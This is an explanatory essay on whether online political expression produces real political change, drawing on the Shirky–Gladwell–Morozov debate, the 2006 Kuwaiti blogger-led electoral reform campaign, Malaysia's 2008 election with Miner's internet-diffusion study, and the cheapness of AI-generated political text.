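# Online political voice, offline action and the reach of AI-generated political content

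## What does it mean to say that online voice matters only when it moves offline?

Online political voice is political expression on the internet, such as blog posts, comments, shares, petitions and profile pictures turned green for a cause. It takes almost no effort, and since the early 2000s activists, journalists and political scientists have argued over whether it changes anything. One popular answer is that it matters only once it moves offline, into votes, crowds and organisations. People first gave that answer about blogs and text messages, then about Facebook and Twitter, and now give it about AI-generated political content. Change here means a different election result, a new law or policy, or a shift in measured public opinion, so shares don't count as change, however many there are.

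Clay Shirky opens *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011) with a standard example. In January 2001, allies of the Philippine president, Joseph Estrada, voted in Congress to set aside key evidence at his impeachment trial. Within two hours, thousands of people had converged on a crossroads in Manila. Forwarded text messages helped spread the call, giving the place and telling people to wear black. Filipinos sent close to seven million texts that week, and more than a million people came. The legislators let the evidence in after all, and Estrada was out of office by 20 January. Because all this happened at once, nobody can tell from Manila alone whether the texts were necessary or whether angry people with landlines would have filled the same crossroads.

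### Cheap coordination and its critics

Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, had become the best-known optimist with his book *Here Comes Everybody* (2008). He argues that cheap messaging lets a loose crowd of citizens do some of what only formal organisations could do before. Governments and companies can act in concert because managers direct their members. A loose crowd has no managers, so before cheap messaging it usually could not do much.

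Shirky describes part of the mechanism with a military term, "shared awareness", which means that each person knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. His example is the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, where badly built schools collapsed on children. Corruption in the building trade was already an open secret, and it became public knowledge when grieving parents posted evidence of the damage and of their protests. The authorities allowed reporting at first but began arresting protesters in June. Shirky thinks they could tolerate citizens knowing about the corruption, but feared what would happen once citizens knew that everyone else knew too.

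The other part is the information cascade, which Shirky took from the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's work on the 1989 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. Shirky explains in *The net advantage* that when a small group protests and the regime reacts mildly, people who stayed at home learn that joining is safer than they had thought, and some of them join next time. If the regime reacts mildly again, the next most cautious group learns the same thing. A harsh reaction can stop the process, but if it comes late, the regime may lose its legitimacy. Phones and cameras should help at every step, since they show people at home what happened.

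Malcolm Gladwell replied in *The New Yorker* in October 2010 that this gets the psychology of risk wrong. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom?* (2011) summarizes his argument. The four students who began the 1960 lunch-counter sit-ins against segregation in Greensboro, North Carolina, were two pairs of college roommates from the same dormitory, and three of them had gone to high school together. Gladwell argued that these strong ties gave them the courage to face likely violence. Online networks consist mostly of weak ties, between acquaintances or strangers. Weak ties are good for spreading new ideas, and they once helped strangers recover a phone from a New York taxi, but in his view they do not supply discipline, strategy or hierarchy. More than a million people had joined the Save Darfur Coalition's Facebook page, but few of them had done anything further for people in Sudan.

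Critics disputed both parts of this argument. Dash (2010), in *Make The Revolution*, quoted Gladwell's complaint that social media's "evangelists" take a Facebook friend for a real friend, and pointed out that it isn't clear who these evangelists are. Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010) disputed the history, arguing that the civil-rights movement was not very hierarchical because local leaders generally decided whether to bring Martin Luther King's organisation into town and could veto plans they disliked. In the Greensboro example, ties between roommates explain why the first four protesters took part, but not why crowds followed. One of those who followed, in a line that Nonprofit Quarterly repeats, remembered that "it was like a fever" and that everyone wanted to go, which sounds rather like a cascade.

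Shirky answered that the charge was "correct but not central". He agreed that barely committed people cannot click their way to a better world, but argued that one cannot infer from this what committed people can do with the same tools. He cited protests in South Korea, India and Chile, where organisers had used social media to coordinate street action that put participants at physical risk. Gladwell asked in reply, as quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, "did social media solve a problem that actually needed solving?" He argued that earlier revolutions had managed without it, and Shirky responded by citing the protests in Manila.

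The other critic, Evgeny Morozov, grew up in Belarus and spent 2006 to 2008 on Western-funded projects that promoted democracy through blogging in the former Soviet Union. He quit because he thought the work was sometimes hurting the people it was meant to help. Morozov (2009), in *How dictators watch us on the web*, describes how young people used the blogging service LiveJournal to announce flash mobs after the disputed Belarusian election of March 2006. At these brief gatherings they did something harmless, such as eating ice cream together. Police arrested them, and the photographs spread abroad. The authorities then began reading the LiveJournal page, a part of the story that Western admirers usually leave out. Officers arrived before the participants, took their own pictures, and matched them with the ones the protesters had posted. The security service questioned many of those it identified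 and threatened some with suspension from university. Lohmann's fence-sitters, having watched the state's response, "went searching for higher fences", in Morozov's phrase, and soon only hardened activists came.

Morozov's other charge is slacktivism, the idea that easy online gestures satisfy the urge to help and so replace more demanding action. In *Internet freedom doesn’t guarantee real freedom*, an interview with the Indian newspaper DNA, he said he had nothing against Facebook groups but would rather see the people who sign petitions also join offline movements. He feared a generation that thinks signing is enough. In *The Net Delusion*, a talk on his book of that name, Morozov (2011) imagined governments happy to leave such people in a "digital sandbox".

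The most useful point in that talk is the distinction between making protests more effective and making them more likely. Morozov granted that Twitter and Facebook had brought people into the streets in Tunisia a few weeks earlier. But the number of successful protests depends on both how many are attempted and what share succeed, so a tool could raise the success rate while reducing the number of attempts. He had only suggestive evidence for such a reduction. He said that East Germans who could watch Western television preferred its soap operas and were less politically active than those who could not receive it. This evidence concerns a different medium, and it compares regions, which differ in many other ways.

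By then the two men agreed more than their reputations suggested. Shirky had accepted that his book described how citizens coordinate but left out how regimes respond ("I stand corrected"). In their face-to-face debate, *Digital Power and Its Discontents* (Morozov and Shirky, 2010), he volunteered that a protest that is easy and safe to organise is less of a protest, and may draw off energy that could go elsewhere. They still disagreed about the balance of power between citizens and states. Shirky expected citizens to come out ahead in some countries, because a state that shuts down phones to stop a protest also damages its economy. Morozov expected states to avoid this problem by tailoring censorship to the individual, so that an investment banker could read everything and a human-rights activist almost nothing.

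Neither side could prove its case. Patrick Meier, a researcher then writing a dissertation on technology and resistance to repressive regimes, complained in iRevolutions' *Digital Activism and the Puffy Clouds of Anecdote Heaven* that each side was answering anecdotes with anecdotes. Morozov's own best pair of examples shows the difficulty. A Facebook-aided protest against the FARC guerrillas in Colombia drew huge crowds. The next year, the same group used the same methods to organize a protest against Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. It hoped for 50 million people worldwide and got a few thousand. Something other than the tools made the difference.

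### From message to outcome

A message leads to a political outcome only if four steps all succeed. Someone has to see the message, already believe it or come to believe it, and act on it. An institution, such as a parliament, a ministry, a police force or an electorate's returning officer, then has to respond.

For example, suppose a post reaches 100,000 voters, 2% of them change their minds, and half of those vote, which makes 1,000 votes. Doubling either the audience or the share who are convinced doubles that total, but writing twice as many posts adds nothing unless more people read them or the posts are more convincing. Whether 1,000 votes matter then depends on the institution. They can decide a seat with a margin of 300 votes, but not one with a margin of 30,000.

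The first two steps are usually called receiving and accepting a message, and the political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that persuasion requires both, in that order. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use this to criticise most research on AI persuasion. In a typical study, researchers pay participants to read a text or talk to a chatbot, then ask for their opinions. This measures acceptance only among people who have already received the message. Actual campaigns spend a great deal on advertising, canvassing and phone banks to get people to receive their message in the first place.

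Zaller's steps describe persuasion, which means changing what someone thinks or whom they favour. Mobilisation means getting people to act on views they already hold, so it needs a different audience. A blog that only supporters read is close to useless for persuasion but may be ideal for mobilisation, since supporters are the people who might turn up. The quarrel of 2008 to 2012 was mostly about mobilisation. Gladwell's roommates and Morozov's petition-signers already knew which side they were on, and the disagreement was over what would get such people to take a risk.

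An institution can respond without conceding anything. Morozov told Shirky about a young man who died in police custody in Yunnan, China. Thousands of angry comments appeared online. The authorities left them up, invited the public to apply to be "netizen investigators", and sent 15 to inspect the prison. The investigators wrote an inconclusive report and the anger subsided. People later found out that nearly all 15 were current or former employees of the state media. People had seen the message, believed it and acted on it, at least online, and the institution had responded, but the complaints achieved nothing.

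### Three readings of the claim

"It has to move offline" can mean several things, and people slide between them.

On the weak reading, online voice matters only if it leads somebody at least to vote. For elections this is close to a truism. Voting is an offline act nearly everywhere (Estonians can vote over the internet, but casting a ballot is still different from posting), so an online message can change a result only through people who cast ballots. A counterexample would be an election result that changed without any change in who voted or how they voted, which is hard to even describe without fraud. The weak reading has more content when the outcome is a policy, because a minister can back down before anyone votes.

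The middle reading requires the content to travel through offline talk, print or meetings. It has a precedent in the work of the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld on American voters. They found that mass media alone did not change minds. People took in opinions from the media and then formed their own in conversation with friends, family and colleagues. Shirky accepts this but argues, against the middle reading, that the conversation can happen online. Many of the teenage girls who protested in Seoul in 2008 against imports of American beef had picked up their politics in the discussion section of a boy band's fan site, which had around 800,000 active members. Because they did go out and protest, the case doesn't count against a reading that requires crowds. It does suggest that a web forum can serve the same purpose as conversation at home. Better evidence against the middle reading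 would be voters who saw some content only on a screen and were swayed as much as those who also heard it from neighbours or read it in a newspaper. The Malaysian election of 2008 is one place to look for such evidence.

Under the strong reading, online voice matters only when people visibly act together, by marching, striking or occupying a square. Gladwell and Morozov come closest to this view, though neither put it so bluntly. Failed uprisings, though often cited, don't test it. Iran's Green Movement filled the streets in 2009 and lost, which shows that a crowd is not sufficient, but the strong reading is only that a crowd is necessary. Successes such as Manila can't settle the matter either, since the texts and the crowd came together. A counterexample would be an institution that gave way to online pressure without a crowd. Morozov, himself a skeptic, offers a possible counterexample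 when he concedes that online campaigners in China have got corrupt local officials sacked. Shirky has another from Bahrain, where the government blocked Google Earth after a map of the royal family's land seizures began to circulate. The ban made the map famous, and the government lifted it after four days. These are small concessions, and Shirky does not report that anyone got any land back, but they cast doubt on a strong reading with no exceptions. It remains unclear how large an outcome online pressure can win by itself, and whether officials yield to it only because they expect a crowd to follow. In Kuwait in 2006, a campaign for electoral reform had both bloggers and street protests, so it's possible to ask what each contributed.

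Some scholars would reject this question. *Online Activism in the Middle East* (2017), an excerpt in Arab Media & Society from a book on activists in Egypt and Kuwait, quotes Shani Orgad's view that researchers can no longer separate online from offline. The 2009 protests in Iran lend this view some support. When the government cut communications, protesters in Tehran shouted slogans from their rooftops at night. The shouting used no technology, but Shirky credits it to the videos and photographs that had shown protesters how many others agreed. Although people's lives don't divide neatly into online and offline, their acts are separate enough to ask whether the same thing would have happened without the post, or without the march. A more serious concern in the excerpt is that researchers who study only famous successes may be studying activism in which online platforms merely happened to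 be present.

### Cheap text, expensive attention

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, raise these questions again because they make political content cheaper to write but leave other costs roughly unchanged. Blogs and social networks made publishing nearly free, but someone still had to write each post. An LLM can write a thousand versions of a post, each for a different reader, for very little money. Governments can use LLMs this way too. According to iRevolutions, Morozov's 2009 essay put the number of commentators China paid to steer online discussion at 280,000. A state that wants to fake grassroots support, known as astroturfing, no longer needs to pay that many people.

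People have no more time to read than before, though, and joining a march is just as uncomfortable and risky. Gladwell's question to Shirky applies with little change: did a shortage of text ever hold a political movement back? If not, making text easier to produce should matter less than the volume of it suggests. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them, and concluded that the obstacle was getting people exposed.

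Getting voters' attention may be becoming less of an obstacle. A campaign has to pay to reach voters who would rather be doing something else, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an election has sought out the information. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to rise as more people use chatbots, and chatbot use has grown. Even then, the voter has only reached Zaller's second step, and may have changed their mind but hasn't yet acted.

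## What did Kuwait's bloggers achieve in 2006, and what did the street add?

On 16 April 2006 a Kuwaiti blog called on its readers to campaign for a new electoral map, and on 17 July the country's parliament adopted that map by 60 votes to 2. Few online campaigns of the period ended in anything as definite as a new law. But the campaigners also spent much of May outside parliament in orange T-shirts, and many members of parliament already agreed with them, so it is unclear how much credit the blogs deserve.

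### Why reformers wanted fewer districts

The Al Sabah family rules Kuwait, and the emir appoints the prime minister. This shapes the National Assembly, where cabinet ministers, up to 15 of them unelected, vote alongside the 50 elected members (Albloshi 2018, *Social Activism and Political Change in Kuwait Since 2006*). From 1981, voters chose the elected members in 25 districts, with the top two candidates in each winning seats. Gause (2013), in *Nabiha 5*, the most detailed account of the campaign, says the ruling family imposed this map while parliament was suspended, replacing ten larger districts. The aim was to dilute the votes of the Shia minority and the Arab nationalist opposition and to give the tribes more seats.

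In 1981 Kuwait's electoral districts had between 1,300 and 2,800 registered voters each, all of them men, according to Tavana's *Five for Kuwait*. Votes were worth buying in districts this small, because 200 bought votes are a tenth of the electorate in a district of 2,000 but only 2% in one five times as large. By the 2000s newspapers were covering the price of a vote in each district much as they covered share prices. Small districts also suited "service MPs", who backed the government's proposals in return for access to state benefits. Reformers wanted five districts with ten seats each. They expected this to make bribery too expensive, and hoped that candidates who had to appeal to a fifth of the country would campaign on something other than their tribe.

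The idea of having fewer electoral districts did not originate with bloggers. In 2003 a ministerial committee considered having ten, five or one, but parliament never took up its report because the members had all won under the existing map. Early in 2006, after a succession crisis in January had brought a new emir to the throne, a second committee scored maps of five, ten and 25 districts on 11 criteria, including vote-buying and equality between voters, and recommended five. Some cabinet ministers supported the recommendation, while others worried about offending the tribes and preferred ten. On 8 April a parliamentary committee recommended keeping all 25.

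### From a blog post to a vote

Kuwaiti students overseas ran the blog, KuwaitJunior, with one of the campaign's organisers. In January it had carried running news of the succession. After the first call on 16 April, the organisers added an orange logo and a second website on 27 April, where they listed contact details for ministers and members of parliament and asked readers to press the cabinet to support five districts. KuwaitJunior also posted a picture of three ministers whom the organisers suspected of working against the plan, over the slogan "either Kuwait or corruption". Gause doesn't report that any minister changed his mind as a result.

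The cabinet was due to settle its position at the Sayf Palace on 5 May. Gause says the call to demonstrate there went out by text message, email and the websites. Mary Ann Tétreault, who was in Kuwait for that year's election, gives a more casual account in her 2006 article for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East. She writes that a core of about a dozen activists texted their friends on impulse, and the friends forwarded the message to their own. The organisers expected a few dozen people. KuwaitJunior put the turnout at 400, but an organiser later told Gause it was 200, which is also Tétreault's figure. The lower number is probably safer, since an organiser has no reason to understate his own crowd.

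Only two hundred people demonstrated, but Kuwaitis seldom did so, and the ministers had to drive past them on the way in and out. "The prime minister waved to us," one activist told Tétreault. In diwaniyyas, the regular open gatherings in private homes where Kuwaitis talk politics, the organisers then heard that ministers kept asking why everyone was wearing orange. Around this time the campaign got its lasting slogan, "Nabiha khamsa", Kuwaiti Arabic for "we want it to be five".

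More than 500 people came to a second rally, held at night outside parliament. The campaigners also publicised meetings at the diwaniyyas of sympathetic members of parliament, which drew large turnouts. Tribal members who opposed the plan also drew large turnouts at their diwaniyyas, apparently without using blogs. The government then adopted the ten-district map but proposed sending it straight to the Constitutional Court, which could have ended reform altogether. It scheduled the vote for 15 May.

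On the evening of 14 May about 1,000 people gathered outside parliament, where they planted Kuwaiti flags in the grass and some slept. Seven or eight members of parliament came out to see them. In the morning the demonstrators went inside, put orange leaflets on the members' desks and filled the public gallery. Once it was clear that the ministers' votes would carry the referral to the court, the 29 members who supported five districts walked out. "It was not organized. It just happened," an organiser said. The gallery was in uproar, and the speaker suspended the session.

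This step is the hardest to imagine replacing with online action, because only members could walk out and the noise that helped stop the vote came from people in the room. The pro-government newspaper al-Watan called the demonstrators' behaviour "against democracy" and quoted a member who said they had turned parliament into "a football field".

The stoppage lasted a day. On 16 May security forces in riot gear kept demonstrators out of the building for the first time in Kuwait. Several members went out to join the demonstrators, and the special forces pushed the members back from the gate too. A baton knocked at least one demonstrator to the ground. The 29 boycotted the session, and in their absence the government won its vote. The campaign had so far failed, despite using blogs, text messages, a sit-in and a packed gallery.

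That evening more than 4,000 people came to the largest rally of the campaign. Gause credits the movement with staging it, but Tétreault says Ahmad al-Saadoun, a member of parliament and former speaker, called it. If she is right, the crowd came at a politician's invitation, though it probably would not have formed without the smaller crowds before it.

On 17 May three of the 29 submitted a motion of no confidence in the prime minister, the first in Kuwait's history. They would hardly have dared a few years earlier. Until 2003 the prime minister was always also the crown prince, and Albloshi explains that members avoided damaging the reputation of a future emir. The government now offered to drop the court referral if the 29 accepted ten districts. Some of them were tempted and urged the organisers to agree, but the organisers refused. At another rally on 19 May, members of the bloc promised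 the crowd that they would accept only five districts.

The emir then dissolved parliament, though sources disagree about the date. Tétreault gives 17 May, the day after the largest rally, which makes the decision look like a direct response to the crowd. Gause gives 20 May, and Tavana and Albloshi give 21 May. By then the prime minister, the emir's nephew, was facing a vote on whether he would keep his job. The later dates are more likely, because Gause cites newspapers of 18 and 20 May that describe the standoff as ongoing. If so, the emir had both the protests and the vote as reasons to act.

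During the election campaign that followed, the bloggers exposed vote-buying, which Kuwait's newspapers had not done. A woman wrote on KuwaitJunior that two men had offered her a Chanel handbag for her vote. She didn't name the candidate, but it soon became public knowledge that she meant Jamal al-Umar. The organisers sent a woman undercover to bargain with the vote-buyers, and when her video camera failed she recorded them on her phone. Newspapers reprinted the more sensational blog posts, so the story spread well beyond blog readers. Four young men then confronted al-Umar at one of his campaign events, and his assistants beat them up and threw them out. On 29 June, al-Umar came second in his district and won a seat.

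Elsewhere the movement did much better. Tétreault counts 35 winners whom it had endorsed in return for a pledge to fight corruption. According to Tavana, 21 of the 29 kept their seats, while nine of the 18 members who had signed a statement against the plan lost theirs. It's hard to know how many votes the endorsements moved, because by June most liberal and Islamist groups had come out for five districts, and many candidates had put on orange once they saw that it was popular. Brown and Bishara (2006), in *Kuwaitis Vote for a New Parliament...And Maybe a New Electoral System*, called this alliance of liberals and Islamists rare in the region. On 7 July another 2,000 people rallied outside parliament to remind the winners of their promise. Ten days later the ministers and nearly everyone else voted for five districts, and the gallery was again full of people in orange.

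### How much was the bloggers' doing?

The bloggers can't take credit for the five-district plan, which came from a government committee, or for its support among the elected members. At the beginning of April, 23 members were gathering behind the ten-district map. On 17 April, 29 of them signed a statement in favour of five districts, but KuwaitJunior had made its first call only the day before, so the campaign could have done little to change their minds. Bloggers had been arguing about districts for some time before that, which may have helped a little.

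The 29 were a majority of the 50 elected members but a minority of those entitled to vote, because ministers could vote too. The campaign therefore had to get the government to change its position. Luckily for the campaign, the cabinet was divided, which made pressure harder to ignore. The oil minister, a member of the ruling family, led the resistance, while other ministers openly preferred five constituencies.

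The organisers also had political experience and already knew one another. Most of the core group were Kuwaiti liberals. They had run against Islamists in student elections at Kuwait University and among Kuwaiti students in the United States, and a few had volunteered in American election campaigns. In 2005 several had helped organise a large demonstration for women's right to vote, as part of a campaign that used email and text messages. Malcolm Gladwell's argument about strong ties fits these people fairly well. It even fits the texts of 5 May, which most people received from someone they knew.

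Hardly anyone read blogs. *Blogging the New Arab Public* (Lynch, 2007) called Arab blogging "the activity of a tiny elite". About a tenth of people in the Arab world used the internet, and the site that collected Kuwait's blogs listed about 300 active ones. The National's *In Kuwait, bloggers are big news*, written about two years after the campaign, describes an urban middle class with university degrees. One blogger in the article says that a poor man has neither the time nor the money for an internet connection.

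Lynch didn't think this made blogs irrelevant, because so many of their readers were activists, journalists and politicians. That is a good point about mobilisation, since a campaign that wants 200 people outside a palace only needs to reach the right few hundred in time. The wider public got the argument from newspapers, candidates' tents and diwaniyyas, as the middle reading of the claim would predict.

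Lynch also thought that political openings usually come before the blogging that exploits them, and Kuwait's experience supports his view. Before 2006, most observers considered Kuwait's bloggers rather uninterested in politics. Then, within six months, the bloggers had a succession crisis, a split cabinet and an early election to write about.

Tavana gives the technology more credit. He calls the movement's reliance on new media the most important reason for its success, because a loose network could grow without a headquarters and pass on news that the established press left out. He is surely right about speed, since the campaign went from its first post to a demonstration in under three weeks, and to a crowd of thousands in a month. Hoetjes (2020) argues more modestly in *Contest in Cyberspace*, a doctoral thesis on Kuwait and Oman, that the internet gave people there new opportunities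 for "brokerage", which means connecting groups that had little contact before, and for spreading protest from one group to another. KuwaitJunior, with editors on two continents, is a fair example. But Tavana's own account also includes a divided elite and an already prominent issue, and it's not clear how he ranks the media above those.

Without the movement, Kuwait would probably have ended up with ten districts or a court case. By 17 May the government was offering ten, the Muslim Brotherhood was rallying for a compromise along those lines, and some of the 29 wanted to accept. The organisers' refusal mattered because they could fill the square outside parliament and make members repeat their promises to the crowd. The blogs and text messages brought those crowds together and kept them informed. Khaled al-Otaibi, one of the campaigners, gave The National a similar account, saying that parliament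 hesitated, the bloggers discussed it, "and then we went on the streets and demanded it".

The Kuwaiti case is consistent with the strong reading, under which online voice has no effect until people visibly act together. It can't confirm that reading, because nobody in Kuwait tried to win the new electoral map through online activity alone.

### What lasted

The movement broke up almost as soon as it won. Its organisers joined existing groups or went back to their careers. Bloggers kept some of their standing for a while, but a case reported by The National shows its limits. In 2007 police arrested Bashar al-Sayegh, a newspaper editor, over a comment about the emir that a reader had posted on al-Sayegh's website. Bloggers protested outside the intelligence services' offices. The authorities soon released al-Sayegh, but the man who wrote the comment got two and a half years in prison.

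The new map stayed, but it didn't do what reformers had expected. Gause found that vote-buying continued after 2006, though perhaps less of it. Tribal loyalties mattered as much as ever in the elections of 2008 and 2009. Tribes kept holding illegal primaries, and most of their voters then supported the resulting ticket. The reformers had overlooked that a tribe that agrees on its candidates beforehand can vote as a bloc as easily in a big district as in a small one. The organised political groups, which fewer districts were supposed to help, mostly shrank. The Muslim Brotherhood's party fell from six seats in 2006 to one in 2009. Tavana adds that the map put the outlying tribal areas into two large districts, and that many people there still see it as proof that the government neglects them.

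The 2006 law gave each voter four votes, so supporters of different opposition groups could back one another's candidates. In the first election of 2012 the opposition won 35 of the 50 seats, but the Constitutional Court annulled that parliament. That October, before the next election, the emir cut the four votes to one by decree, which made such alliances much harder.

The protest against this decree, Karamat Watan ("Dignity of the Nation"), began as a blog on 11 October 2012, a few days before the decree. According to Albloshi, the movement had much of what the 2006 campaign had and in some respects more, including a Twitter account, backing from several established political groups, and rallies in different parts of the country rather than only outside parliament. It failed completely. The police broke up the rallies, often with excessive force, and arrested many protesters, and the government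 stripped some opposition figures of their citizenship. Albloshi attributes the harsher response to the protesters' target, since the 2006 campaigners were arguing with a cabinet, while those in 2012 were defying the emir's own decree and asking for a system in which he would no longer choose the prime minister. They also had no bloc of 29, because parliament had been dissolved, and the opposition groups boycotted the election for a new one.

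The comparison is loose, since the Arab Spring came in between and made Gulf rulers more nervous. Still, it's the closest Kuwait has come to a repeat of 2006, and blogging and street protests weren't enough the second time. Albloshi concludes that street activism in Kuwait works only alongside allies in parliament.

Kuwait no longer has a parliament in which campaigners could find allies. The emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the National Assembly in May 2024 and suspended parliamentary life for up to four years, according to State Media Monitor. The assembly had long been the most influential legislature among the Arab Gulf states, according to Congressional Research Service's *Kuwait*. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* lowered the country's rating from Partly Free to Not Free, and the government now makes laws by decree. A decree in August 2026 took away naturalised citizens' right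 to vote or stand in parliamentary elections, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026).

Online expression has become much more dangerous than it was for the editors of KuwaitJunior. On 5 September 2026 Kuwait's highest court issued final rulings against a group of former members of parliament, activists and bloggers over their posts, some of which had criticised a compulsory fingerprinting and face-scanning scheme. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), the former member Musallam al-Barrak and Ahmed al-Shalimi, whom the organisation identifies only as a user of X, each got three years in prison for spreading "malicious news". The old assembly's records may also be disappearing. CIVICUS Monitor (2026) reported that Jinan Bushehri, another former member, wrote on X in September 2025 that a minister had erased the archive from the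 assembly's main website.

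## Did blogs and online news change Malaysia's 2008 election?

On 8 March 2008 Barisan Nasional (BN, or National Front), which had governed Malaysia in one form or another since independence in 1957, won 140 of the 222 seats in parliament. It stayed in office, but it had won 198 of 219 seats four years earlier. For the first time since 1969, it lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. The opposition parties went from 20 seats to 82, and now governed five of the 13 states instead of one. The prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, soon blamed the internet. *Looking Back at Malaysia’s GE2008* (Chinnasamy and Griffiths, 2013) quotes him as saying, "We certainly lost the Internet war, the cyber-war." The political scientist Khoo Boo Teik wonders, in *Networks in Pursuit of a “Two-Coalition System” in Malaysia*, whether this was self-serving. Blaming the internet could draw attention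 away from how Abdullah had governed.

### A controlled press and an open internet

BN controlled much of what Malaysians read and watched. The economist Luke Miner describes this control in *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Diffusion* (2011), a draft of the main statistical study of the election. Newspapers needed a government permit, and critical ones tended to lose theirs. UMNO, the Malay party that dominates BN, had founded the group that published the oldest Malay daily. UMNO's business allies controlled another company, which owned Malaysia's biggest English-language newspaper, two of the biggest Malay-language newspapers, four TV channels and three radio stations. The government could also detain people without trial for two years at a time.

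The internet escaped most of this because of an industrial policy. In 1996 Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister, launched a high-tech zone south of Kuala Lumpur and promised foreign investors that Malaysia would not censor the internet. The government didn't always keep this promise. Police once raided the news site Malaysiakini and took its computers, and Chinnasamy and Griffiths report that the authorities blocked another site, Malaysia Today, on the afternoon of a large rally in 2007. But most of the time Malaysians could read what they liked online, and by 2008 about 60% of them used the internet.

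Meredith Weiss, a political scientist who studies Malaysian activism, distinguishes between news sites, blogs and social networks. News sites can report things that the licensed press leaves out. Malaysiakini, which two journalists founded in 1999, did this with paid reporters. Most blogs have one writer and no editor. The most popular was Malaysia Today, where Raja Petra Kamarudin, a minor royal, published leaked documents and gossip about powerful people. Social networks such as Facebook make it harder to stay anonymous, and their users mostly choose whom they interact with. They mattered more in the next election than in 2008. The distinction matters because a suppressed fact may change the mind of someone who dislikes the opposition, while a sarcastic blog may only entertain people who already agree with it.

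### What else had changed since 2004

Before 2008, wider internet use had not always brought the opposition more votes. In 1998 Mahathir sacked his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, who then went to prison on charges that many Malaysians thought were invented. Anwar's supporters set up many websites for their movement, Reformasi ("reform"). Yet Khoo points out that connected city voters did not swing to the opposition in the 1999 election. The voters who did were mostly rural Malays with no internet. Many more people were online by 2004, but BN won its biggest victory ever that year.

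Singapore had a higher share of people online than Malaysia, but its ruling party took 66.6% of the vote in 2006 and lost only two of 84 seats. Tang (2009), in *The Networked Electorate*, describes a podcast from that campaign that mocked the government's pursuit of an opposition candidate over a missing form. People downloaded it more than 110,000 times. The comparison is imperfect because Singapore, unlike Malaysia, restricted political podcasts and films during elections, but it is evidence against the idea that internet access alone brings down governments.

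BN's 2004 result was also unusually strong. Abdullah had been prime minister for five months, after 22 years of the combative Mahathir, and was promising to clean up corruption. Some of the swing against BN in 2008 was probably a return to normal. In 1990, before Malaysians had the internet, BN's share of the vote had already fallen to 53%, close to the 52.2% it won in the 2008 state elections, although in 1990 it kept its two-thirds majority in parliament.

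One reason for the difference is that the opposition parties avoided splitting the vote against BN. According to *Power Games* (Hah, 2016), 2008 was the first time they jointly gave BN one-on-one contests across Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. This matters because the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. If BN has 45% in a district and two opposition parties have 30% and 25%, BN wins. If one of the two stands aside and its voters support the other, BN loses by ten points, even though nobody has changed their mind about BN. The opposition's jump from 20 seats to 82 therefore exaggerates how much opinion changed.

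Opinion did shift, and voters had many reasons to change their minds. Islamic officials had buried a well-known mountaineer as a Muslim against his Hindu family's wishes, and the authorities had demolished Hindu temples. At UMNO's 2006 assembly, the education minister waved a Malay dagger and called it a warning. Cable television showed this live, so non-Malay voters didn't need blogs to learn about it. Tang adds rising crime, rising prices, alleged corruption among judges and police, and Mahathir's constant attacks on his successor.

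### Miner's estimate

Miner tried to isolate the internet's effect by comparing results across 427 districts of Peninsular Malaysia in the state assembly elections, which took place on the same day as the national election. Voters in all of these districts had the same prime minister and heard about much the same scandals, so differences in how they voted need some other explanation.

Miner first needed to know where internet access had grown. Official local figures stopped in 2004, so he used IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. A commercial database that websites use to target advertisements gives the nearest city for each address. He counted the addresses for each city, spread the counts across the map, and divided by the number of eligible voters in each district. The measure is rough, since hundreds of people in an internet café may share one address and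 the database is biased towards big cities. Its correlation with a 2004 household survey was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Districts where internet access grew faster swung further against BN. This alone is weak evidence that internet access caused the swing, because companies lay cable where they expect customers, and voters in those places may turn against a government for other reasons. Miner could adjust for ethnicity, income and population density, but not for differences that nobody had recorded.

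Economists handle this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects internet access but doesn't otherwise affect the vote. Miner used the distance from each district to the backbones, the trunk cables of the main internet providers. Connecting a more distant town requires digging a longer trench, so two similar districts could have different levels of internet access because of where a cable happened to run.

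As a made-up example, suppose that districts near a backbone gained ten more connections per 100 voters than similar districts further away, and that BN's vote share fell two points more there. If nearness to the cable affects votes only through the internet, then the ten connections caused the two-point difference, and each extra connection per 100 voters lowered BN's share by 0.2 points. Miner used distances to several cables and adjusted for differences in ethnicity, income, population, land use and roads.

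Nobody can directly test the assumption that being near the cables affected voting only through the internet, so Miner looked for signs that it was false. If districts near the cables were already more inclined to turn against BN, they should have swung harder against it before the cables existed, but he found no such pattern between 1986 and 1990. Two of the backbone cables follow major roads, so he also adjusted for distance to roads, and the result hardly changed. The third follows the railways, which were complete by 1931 and are unlikely to have caused a swing against the government 75 years later.

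These are good checks, but they can't rule out a cause that was new in 2008, when the voters and their complaints were different from those of 1990. For example, roads and railways also carry people to the capital, so districts near a railway may have sent more people to the big 2007 protests there and heard more about them afterwards, though this is speculation. Miner couldn't adjust for distance to the railway because it is the same as distance to the cable. When he used only a road-based cable, however, he got an estimate of similar size, with more uncertainty.

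The published version, *The unintended consequences of internet diffusion* (Miner, 2015), attributes 6.6 percentage points to the internet, nearly half the swing against BN. The 2011 draft attributed about a third of a swing of 11 to 12 points to the internet, and Miner's summary of a 2013 talk also gave a third. Even using the lower estimate, he calculated that without four years of internet growth, BN would have kept three of the four state governments it lost. These estimates are good evidence that the internet had an effect, but weaker evidence of its size, because they range from a third to nearly half of the swing.

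The finding on turnout changed more. The draft linked faster internet growth to higher turnout, but the published paper finds no evidence of any effect. This makes persuasion the more likely explanation, meaning that people who were going to vote anyway voted differently. But turnout could also have stayed level because new opposition voters replaced disillusioned BN supporters who stayed at home. A count of IP addresses also doesn't show whether people were reading Malaysiakini, reading Malaysia Today or using email.

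Miner's result also may not apply where the press is already free. He argues that the internet hurt BN because it carried bad news that the captured press suppressed. In Germany, Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014) found in *E-lections* that internet access lowered turnout and favoured no party.

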